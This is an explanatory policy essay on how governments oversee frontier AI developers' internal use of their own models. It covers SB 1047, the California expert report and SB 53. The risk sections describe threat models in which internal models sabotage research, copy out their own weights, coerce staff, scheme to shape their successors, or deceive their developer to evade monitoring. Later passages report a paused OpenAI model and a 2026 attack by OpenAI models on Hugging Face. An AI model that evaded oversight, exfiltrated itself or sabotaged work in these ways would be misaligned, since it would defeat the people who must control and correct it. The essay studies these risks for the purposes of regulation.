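# Why transparency rather than approval became the compromise on internal AI use

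## Internal use of frontier models and the ways a government can oversee it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and sell access to them. Their engineers also use the models internally to write software, run experiments and help train the next model, often for months before customers get access to them. Many researchers call this internal use "internal deployment".

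Most AI rules grew out of product law, where a company's duties begin when its product reaches the market, so at first they largely didn't cover internal use. Since 2025 several governments have begun to cover it, starting with California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. For the most part, these rules require developers to report on the dangers of internal use, often in confidence to a government body, but not to wait for permission. Critics argue that reporting leaves the main danger in place if nobody who reads the report can stop the use.

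### How internal use differs from release

Researchers define internal use differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, counts a system as internally deployed when only its developer can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, safety evaluation or producing training data, even if customers can also buy access to it. The wider definition is more useful for oversight because a model can keep doing these tasks after it goes on sale.

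The period before release can be long. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. They expect companies to keep some future models in-house for good, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner than the revenue from selling it.

The model usually works under looser restrictions inside the company. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and usage limits. For research, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An internal model may also be allowed to do things that no customer's chatbot can, such as read and edit the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right access can change its standing instructions.

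The other difference is that outsiders see less of internal use. Once a company releases a model, users complain, journalists write about it, and independent researchers and competitors probe it, so a regulator learns a good deal without asking. Internal use produces none of this, and Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator cannot even establish independently which internal systems exist.

### What developers do with their models now

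Stix and colleagues had to infer much of this in April 2025 because there was no public evidence of what permissions internal models held. Developers have since published far more, especially about coding.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest set of figures. As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous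 autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

Claude is also taking on more of Anthropic's research. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program without breaking it. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research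 and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

People mostly choose the goals and check the results, but the volume of work makes checking difficult. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

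These numbers come mostly from the company itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, provided an outside check in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

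Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so a company has a strong reason to buy more as its staff speed up. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Even at that lower share, internal use would be changing how fast the next models arrive.

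### The risks before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, was the first full statement of the problem. Safety policy at the time centred on testing models before public release. METR argued that such testing suits products that mainly endanger the customer, like cars or toys, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. It named three ways this could happen.

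Someone could steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Tests of how the model treats customers do little to prevent this. METR added that a company can stop using a model in an afternoon, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. A power to stop a model's use would therefore not end the risk of theft.

Employees could misuse an internal model. A few people would have access to a very capable system, possibly with its safeguards off, and nobody outside the company would know. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who tampers with the next model's training data so that this model and its successors are secretly loyal to that employee.

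The model could also act against its developer's instructions. According to METR, it could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Tests run just before release come too late to catch any of this.

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues examined a further danger, that AI research could speed itself up unseen. In the scenario they describe, internal models propose ideas for a better model, write the code, run the experiments and merge what works. The better model then takes over the research. If one of these models is "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, it can shape the training of its successors, and each cycle leaves people less able to follow what is happening. A company that went through such a cycle in secret could also gain economic and political power that no government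 had foreseen.

Some of the risk from internal use is now less hypothetical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a new model after it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. On self-accelerating research, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors.

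### Reporting and permission

Other industries also handle dangerous things long before they sell anything, and Stix and colleagues reviewed how US law treats those industries. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must first obtain a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services. It submits plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. The laboratory may not possess the virus until the department approves its registration, even for research that will never lead to a product.

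A company that studies small quantities of a new chemical purely for research may go ahead without asking the Environmental Protection Agency once it has assessed the health risks from the information it has and warned everyone who may come into contact with the substance. New pesticides face stricter rules: testing them before sale requires an experimental use permit, which the agency can refuse if the safety data are too limited.

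The new AI rules are more like the rule for research chemicals than the rule for Ebola, except that the warning goes to the public or a government office, either in addition to the people in the building or instead of them. The early writers on internal use did not ask for the Ebola rule either. Stix and colleagues recommended evaluations before internal use, an oversight board set up by each company, and "targeted transparency" towards selected staff and government agencies. Further government intervention was outside the scope of their report. METR asked for earlier testing, better security, disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

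Several forms of oversight fall between requiring developers to publish a document and requiring them to ask for permission. The table lists five forms of oversight in order of strength. A government can combine them, and the stronger forms usually rely on information from the weaker ones.

| Form of oversight | Who learns what | When | Who decides whether the use goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Everyone learns what the developer publishes, such as its safety rules or a summary of risks | On a set date, or when a model comes out | The developer |
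| Confidential notification | A government body learns details that the public does not see | At intervals, or soon after an incident | The developer |
| Independent audit | Outside assessors see internal evidence and form their own view | During the use or after it, sometimes before | The developer, with a second opinion in hand |
| Power to stop | A public body learns of a danger from reports, audits or its own inquiries | While the use is under way | The developer, until the public body orders a limit or a halt |
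| Approval | A public body examines the evidence for safety | Before the use begins | The public body |

Charnock and colleagues propose what outsiders should know about a company's internal models, including which tasks the company gives them, how long they run without human steering, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They accept that publishing some of this would reveal business secrets to competitors or help an attacker, so they suggest that companies publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

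Confidentiality makes notification easier for companies to accept, but it also removes the outside readers who might spot a mistake. The government office has the developer's own account and no way to check it unless the law provides one.

Outside audits provide a check on a company's internal use of its models. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues report. But an audit's usefulness depends heavily on the terms of access. For its study of research speed, METR agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Audit results can also arrive late. METR published its verdict on the July models in November. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding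 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan that could shorten the delay, under which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company with access close to that of its own risk staff. These embedded evaluators, as laboratories and policymakers call them, could verify practices and report incidents, but the company would still decide what to do about them.

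A power to stop the use of a model lets a public body make that decision instead of leaving it to the company. OpenAI alone decided to pause its model and later to restore limited access. A public body with this power could have ordered the pause or extended it, provided that it knew about the problem. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight can compel. The reporting duties therefore matter even to people who think they are too weak. METR also identified a gap in the power, since an order to stop using a model does not protect its weights from theft.

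Approval is the only form of oversight under which a developer must wait for the government to respond before going ahead. It gives the strongest protection against irreversible harm, but it also delays harmless uses the most. It requires a clear point at which the developer must ask. The Ebola laboratory has one, because it either possesses the virus or does not. Kwon and Casper observe that internal models have no such point, because staff continually retrain them, connect them to other systems and change their permissions, without the fixed versions that customers demand. A government that wanted to require approval for internal use would have to specify which of these changes need new approval.

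## California's SB 1047 and the early licensing proposals

The first detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI included approval requirements. In 2023, researchers, senators and some AI companies suggested that a public body should license the most capable models, often using drug regulation as a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that did not require licenses but would have banned dangerous uses of a model, including by its developer. The governor vetoed it, and the experts he then consulted focused their advice on transparency.

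### Licences in the first proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in some detail. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, argued that governments would need a process for writing safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to make them follow the standards. Governments could monitor developers through registration, mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The mildest way to encourage compliance was voluntary certification. A supervisory authority could go further and fine developers for breaches, or bar the worst offenders from the market. Licensing would act earlier, by requiring a developer to show that it met the standards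 before it could widely release a model, and possibly before it could train one.

Most licensing schemes apply when a product goes on sale, so a licence for development needed its own justification. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a model could be stolen before release, used internally, or never put on sale. METR and Stix and colleagues gave the same reasons two years later. Anderljung and colleagues thought a development licence might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. Their precedents included experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for test flights, and the federal programme for dangerous pathogens such as Ebola.

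These supporters of licensing did not want licences straight away, however. They thought only the highest-risk activities justified one, and only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. For the models of 2023, the burden of licensing might have outweighed the danger. They put disclosure first because governments could start on standards and reporting at once, whereas strict rules written too early might entrench a poor understanding of the technology.

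Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, advised Congress to create "a licensing regime" with security guarantees before deployment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may be sold in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists Microsoft among those who proposed licences and cites a May 2023 report in the magazine Reason that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted an FDA-style agency. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework for an AI law in September 2023. The public seemed receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported pre-approval of certain AI systems by a regulator, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent.

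### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell asked what makes drug approval work, and doubted that frontier AI yet met those conditions. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before it takes a further step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company expects the FDA to set a higher bar than it would set for itself, so it runs more trials than it otherwise would. It will also return to the agency with another drug in a few years, so it has a reason to behave well.

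A drug's molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. Anyone with enough access to an AI model can retrain it or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and either change can affect how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide how much change makes a model new, and it would not know how far one version's test results applied to the next. These problems are harder still inside a developer, where staff change the models continually, as Kwon and Casper observed.

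Drug regulators also mostly know what can go wrong. Many medicines strain the liver, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. For AI, nobody knows whether reliable probabilities exist for the worst outcomes, some of which people may not have imagined yet. Testers who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour tend to look for harms they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach a model to behave well in tests but differently afterwards.

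An AI model that fails a safety test can also spread harm more easily than a drug that fails its trials. The model is still worth stealing, and a laboratory in a less regulated country can build a similar one, whereas there is little risk that anyone will seize the drug for another use. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether approval should start before any deployment, when a developer begins a large training run, makes certain modifications or operates a data centre that holds such models.

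Approval at that stage would cover internal use, but the regulator would have to observe work that happens in private. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funding agencies and registration with the FDA. AI developers document their tests inconsistently and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Even established regulators need many people for this kind of work. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Follow-up is also difficult for the FDA. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

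Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval for AI. It would help a regulator that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and that the firms supplying the computing power may be able to detect large training runs. Drug approval itself grew out of a weaker law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which let the federal government inspect and remove medicines already on the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell thought lighter AI rules, such as registration and reporting, might similarly teach regulators what to measure.

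This history supports starting with something less than approval, but not with disclosure alone, since the 1906 act already included a power to take products off the market. Carpenter and Ezell also saw a danger in learning slowly, because society may not be able to recover and apply the lesson if the most severe risks materialise in the meantime.

### What SB 1047 required

California tried a policy between disclosure and approval. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, originally would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version. Legislators later assigned governance to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener told reporters that governments had a history of waiting for technology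 to do harm and "then wringing our hands".

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a listed cause, or comparably grave harm. The listed causes included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by a model under little supervision that would be serious crimes if a person committed them.

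A developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

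One required part of the protocol bore directly on AI research, because the developer had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The following year, Stix and colleagues made a similar worry central to their account of internal use.

SB 1047's central rule barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Under the same condition, the developer could not use the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law. The ban would therefore have covered internal uses such as an engineer having the model write the company's software. On a plain reading, it would also have covered using the model to help train its successor, because the exemption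 was for training "the covered model" itself. Ordinary safety testing was outside the ban, although the precautions required before training still applied. The bill never took effect, so no court has interpreted this wording.

The table shows how the main duties applied to a model that the developer never released.

| Duty under SB 1047 | When | Whether it covered a model kept inside the company |
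|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability and written protocol | Before training | Yes |
| Assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm, with records and safeguards | Before release, or before use beyond training and evaluation | Yes |
| Ban where the risk is unreasonable | At release and during use | Yes, except for the model's own training and evaluation, or legal compliance |
| Statement of compliance to the Attorney General | Within 30 days after first release or first such use, then yearly | The first statement, yes; the yearly ones only while the model was in "commercial or public use", which the bill did not define |
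| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yes |
| Report of a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Yes |

Under SB 1047, a developer would have carried out its own assessment, decided whether the risk was reasonable, and gone ahead without needing a licence. The Attorney General might not have learned of the decision until 30 days later. The Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance, including the thresholds for which models the law covered, but not the models themselves.

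To enforce the bill, the Attorney General could sue a developer after a breach and ask for damages or an injunction, a court order that could have required the developer to stop using the model. If the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat breach. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, the maximum penalty for a first breach was about $10 million.

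An injunction would have let the Attorney General stop internal use, but only after persuading a judge. The bill's reporting duties and its protection for employees who went to the Attorney General would have helped provide evidence for such a case. Proving that a developer had been careless might still have been difficult. Courts were to consider, among other things, how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers, which would be a weak test if the whole industry had missed the same risk.

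The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the required safeguards mostly amounted to having, disclosing and following a policy. That fairly describes much of the text, but a developer with a published policy could still have broken the ban.

### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted it. OpenAI's opposition did not necessarily reverse Altman's 2023 position, because a federal agency is different from a state law that makes developers liable. But his support for approval in principle had not led the company to back the strongest bill on offer.

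Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to which systems the bill covered and to the evidence behind it, rather than to regulation itself. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He did not mention internal use, and his veto was not a rejection of licensing, because the bill did not require a licence.

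Newsom's first objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". This objection carries less weight for internal use than for public release. Concern about AI research centres on the few companies that have the strongest general-purpose models and enough computing power to build their successors. Those companies spend heavily on training, so a cost threshold covers most of them, though it needs revision as training becomes cheaper.

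Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection has some merit, since a developer would have had to assess a model whether it planned to use it to summarise meetings or to run experiments. But the ban depended on the risk, and a rule based on context would probably treat internal use more strictly, because a model that can edit its developer's code and start training runs is in a high-risk setting.

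Governor Newsom also demanded rules based on "empirical evidence and science". This was his strongest point about internal use, because outsiders knew almost nothing about it in 2024. But outsiders could get that evidence only from the companies, so a governor who wanted evidence before restricting internal use had a reason to require disclosure first.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

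On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, led a working group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report offered principles for future bills and took no position on any particular one.

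The working group organised much of its advice around the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by Bengio. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence and AI capabilities jump suddenly, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk. The working group responded by choosing policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and the reporting of harmful incidents.

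The dilemma does not settle the choice between disclosure and approval. Someone who expects sudden and irreversible harm could use it to argue for licences. But if the danger turns out to be small, a government loses less by requiring disclosure, since companies already have much of the information. Bommasani and colleagues also thought governments could act before harm occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

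They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and several companies had reported that their models were at or near their own warning levels for biological or cyber risks. Other research suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might understate the danger.

The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should use what they know and have someone independent check it. The group drew this lesson from industries where companies had hidden their own findings. Tobacco firms confirmed privately that smoking was harmful while telling the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such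 projections speculative. In both cases the people with the best information had a financial reason to misrepresent it, so the working group considered transparency necessary but insufficient.

Verification is harder for internal models. Bommasani and colleagues wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems, noting that most major models were available to the public in some form. Internal models aren't, so these researchers could examine one only if the developer gave them access. The group's whistleblower proposals apply more easily to internal models. It suggested that protection might extend to employees who report dangerous conduct that violates a company's safety policy but no law, which could well include reckless use of an internal model.

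The working group addressed internal deployment directly and gave it more emphasis in June than in its March draft. It cited Stix and colleagues and warned that AI systems could be difficult to control during training and inside the companies, as well as after release. It noted that rules for internal deployment are common for risky new technologies, and gave the example of biosecurity, where regulation covers laboratory research whether or not anything reaches the public.

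That comparison could support a stricter policy than the working group asked for, because the American rules on Ebola require approval in advance. The group called only for an "appropriate degree of transparency and accountability", and did not say what a developer should report about internal use, or to whom. The subjects it listed for disclosure were training data, safety and security practices, tests before release and effects after release. Its proposed system for reporting harmful incidents also focused on models already in public use.

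Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that companies can disclose a great deal and change nothing, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They replied that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and civil society put pressure on companies, and that governments should plan in advance how they will act on what they learn. The argument about public pressure is much weaker for internal use, because much of the useful detail is commercially sensitive. The working group suggested disclosing such information only to the government, provided that the government could keep it secure. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted this approach for internal use, with confidential summaries of developers' risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

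## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage the dangers of internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks they find. It doesn't require them to get permission for internal use, or give the state power to stop it. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that share most of its wording. New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill that banned dangerous internal use, but the governor approved it on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law.

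### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training a smaller model and then improving it. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

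Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish some basic information when it releases a model. Only large developers have to publish safety rules and report on internal use.

Revenue is an odd test for internal use. A company could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and keep it for its own research. If it sold little, California would not require it to produce safety rules or a summary of internal risks. This doesn't affect Anthropic or OpenAI, whose annual revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, but it could matter for a new company.

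The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the computing threshold may also miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. A model below the threshold falls outside the internal-use rules even if its developer is very large. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

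Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
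- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "storage" and "use" in the definition of catastrophic risk cover models that never leave the company. The definition fits theft and sabotage better than it fits the worry that AI research could speed itself up unseen. A developer whose models do most of its research has not created a catastrophic risk unless an incident is a foreseeable result.

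### What developers must publish about internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Three of the framework's ten required subjects concern models inside the company. The developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by insiders as well as outsiders. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

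These subjects fairly closely match the dangers METR described in January 2025. The rule on extensive use also treats the start of heavy internal use as a decision that deserves a review, much like a release. But the act does not define "extensively", so each developer decides when its internal use has become extensive. Because internal models change continually, that point may not be obvious.

The act sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents. According to the Assembly committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. A company could comply whether it reviews internal risks every week or once a year, as long as it describes its practice and keeps to it.

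Developers must review the framework at least once a year. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years.

The public learns much less about any particular internal model. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, no matter how long the company uses it or for what work.

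### The confidential summaries

For internal models, SB 53 relies on reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A large developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

Because of the word "any", this duty covers only the assessments a developer actually makes. The act leaves their number and content to the developer's own framework. If a company's framework promises to assess each new model before staff use it widely, the company must do so and report the results, but it will have less to report if the framework promises less.

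The quarterly schedule is another weakness, because a developer could finish a model, use it internally and release it between two summaries. Cal OES might then first learn of the risks of internal use after the release.

Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to people with "a specific need to know the information". The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or researcher can't obtain them by request. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

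The act sets almost no rules for what happens after Cal OES receives a summary of internal use. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the act doesn't require it to review the summaries or entitle it to see the full assessments behind them. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 will cover anonymised incidents, so the act doesn't ensure that even legislators will learn what the summaries contain.

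Developers file through a secure online portal, described in Cal OES's public guide, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The portal also takes incident reports, including those from members of the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law after its first year, argues that California's choices in carrying it out will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Some of the most important choices concern the summaries, because the statute leaves so much about them undecided. Cal OES could learn a good deal about internal use by reading them closely and asking questions, but the law does not require it to do either.

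### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 also requires frontier developers of any size to report "critical safety incidents". The act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
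- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. The developer must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the state should at least be able to count those incidents.

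Of these events, only deception by a model can require a report before anyone has been harmed. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground unless it led to death or injury. This is a serious omission for internal use, because the state could help most between the theft and the first harm.

The rule on deception is also narrow. It does not cover a model that openly disobeys its instructions, or one that deceives another company but not its developer. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks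 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

A report may also come too late for anyone to establish what happened. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. When an incident happens inside a company, most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, so an investigator who arrives two weeks later depends on what the company has saved.

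### What the state can enforce

The most demanding rule in SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), companies can choose their methods and standards but must then keep to their commitments. Leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 allows the Attorney General to sue a developer that breaks its own.

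This could restrict internal use considerably. If a developer's framework says that staff will not let a model run AI research until certain safeguards are in place, going ahead without them is illegal. This is the closest SB 53 comes to banning dangerous internal use, but developers decide what their own frameworks prohibit.

The rule also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. A developer can change an inconvenient commitment without anyone's consent, though if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Publication does put some pressure on developers, because critics can see that a company has weakened its rules and can challenge its reasons.

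Developers also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer may not misstate whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition isn't limited to published documents, so on a plain reading it also covers the confidential summaries to Cal OES, where a company couldn't claim that its internal safeguards work when its own tests have shown that they don't.

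An employee would probably be the one to notice a false statement. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who uses the internal models but has no responsibility for safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

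Civil penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the act but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

SB 53 omits the power SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General to ask a court to halt the use of a dangerous model. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees against retaliation, though the Attorney General might find a suitable remedy under other laws, which it leaves intact. If a developer discovers that an internal model has deceived its monitors, it can comply with SB 53 by reporting the incident within 15 days and describing the risk accurately in its next summary. It can keep using the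 model unless its own framework forbids this.

### The bargain of September 2025
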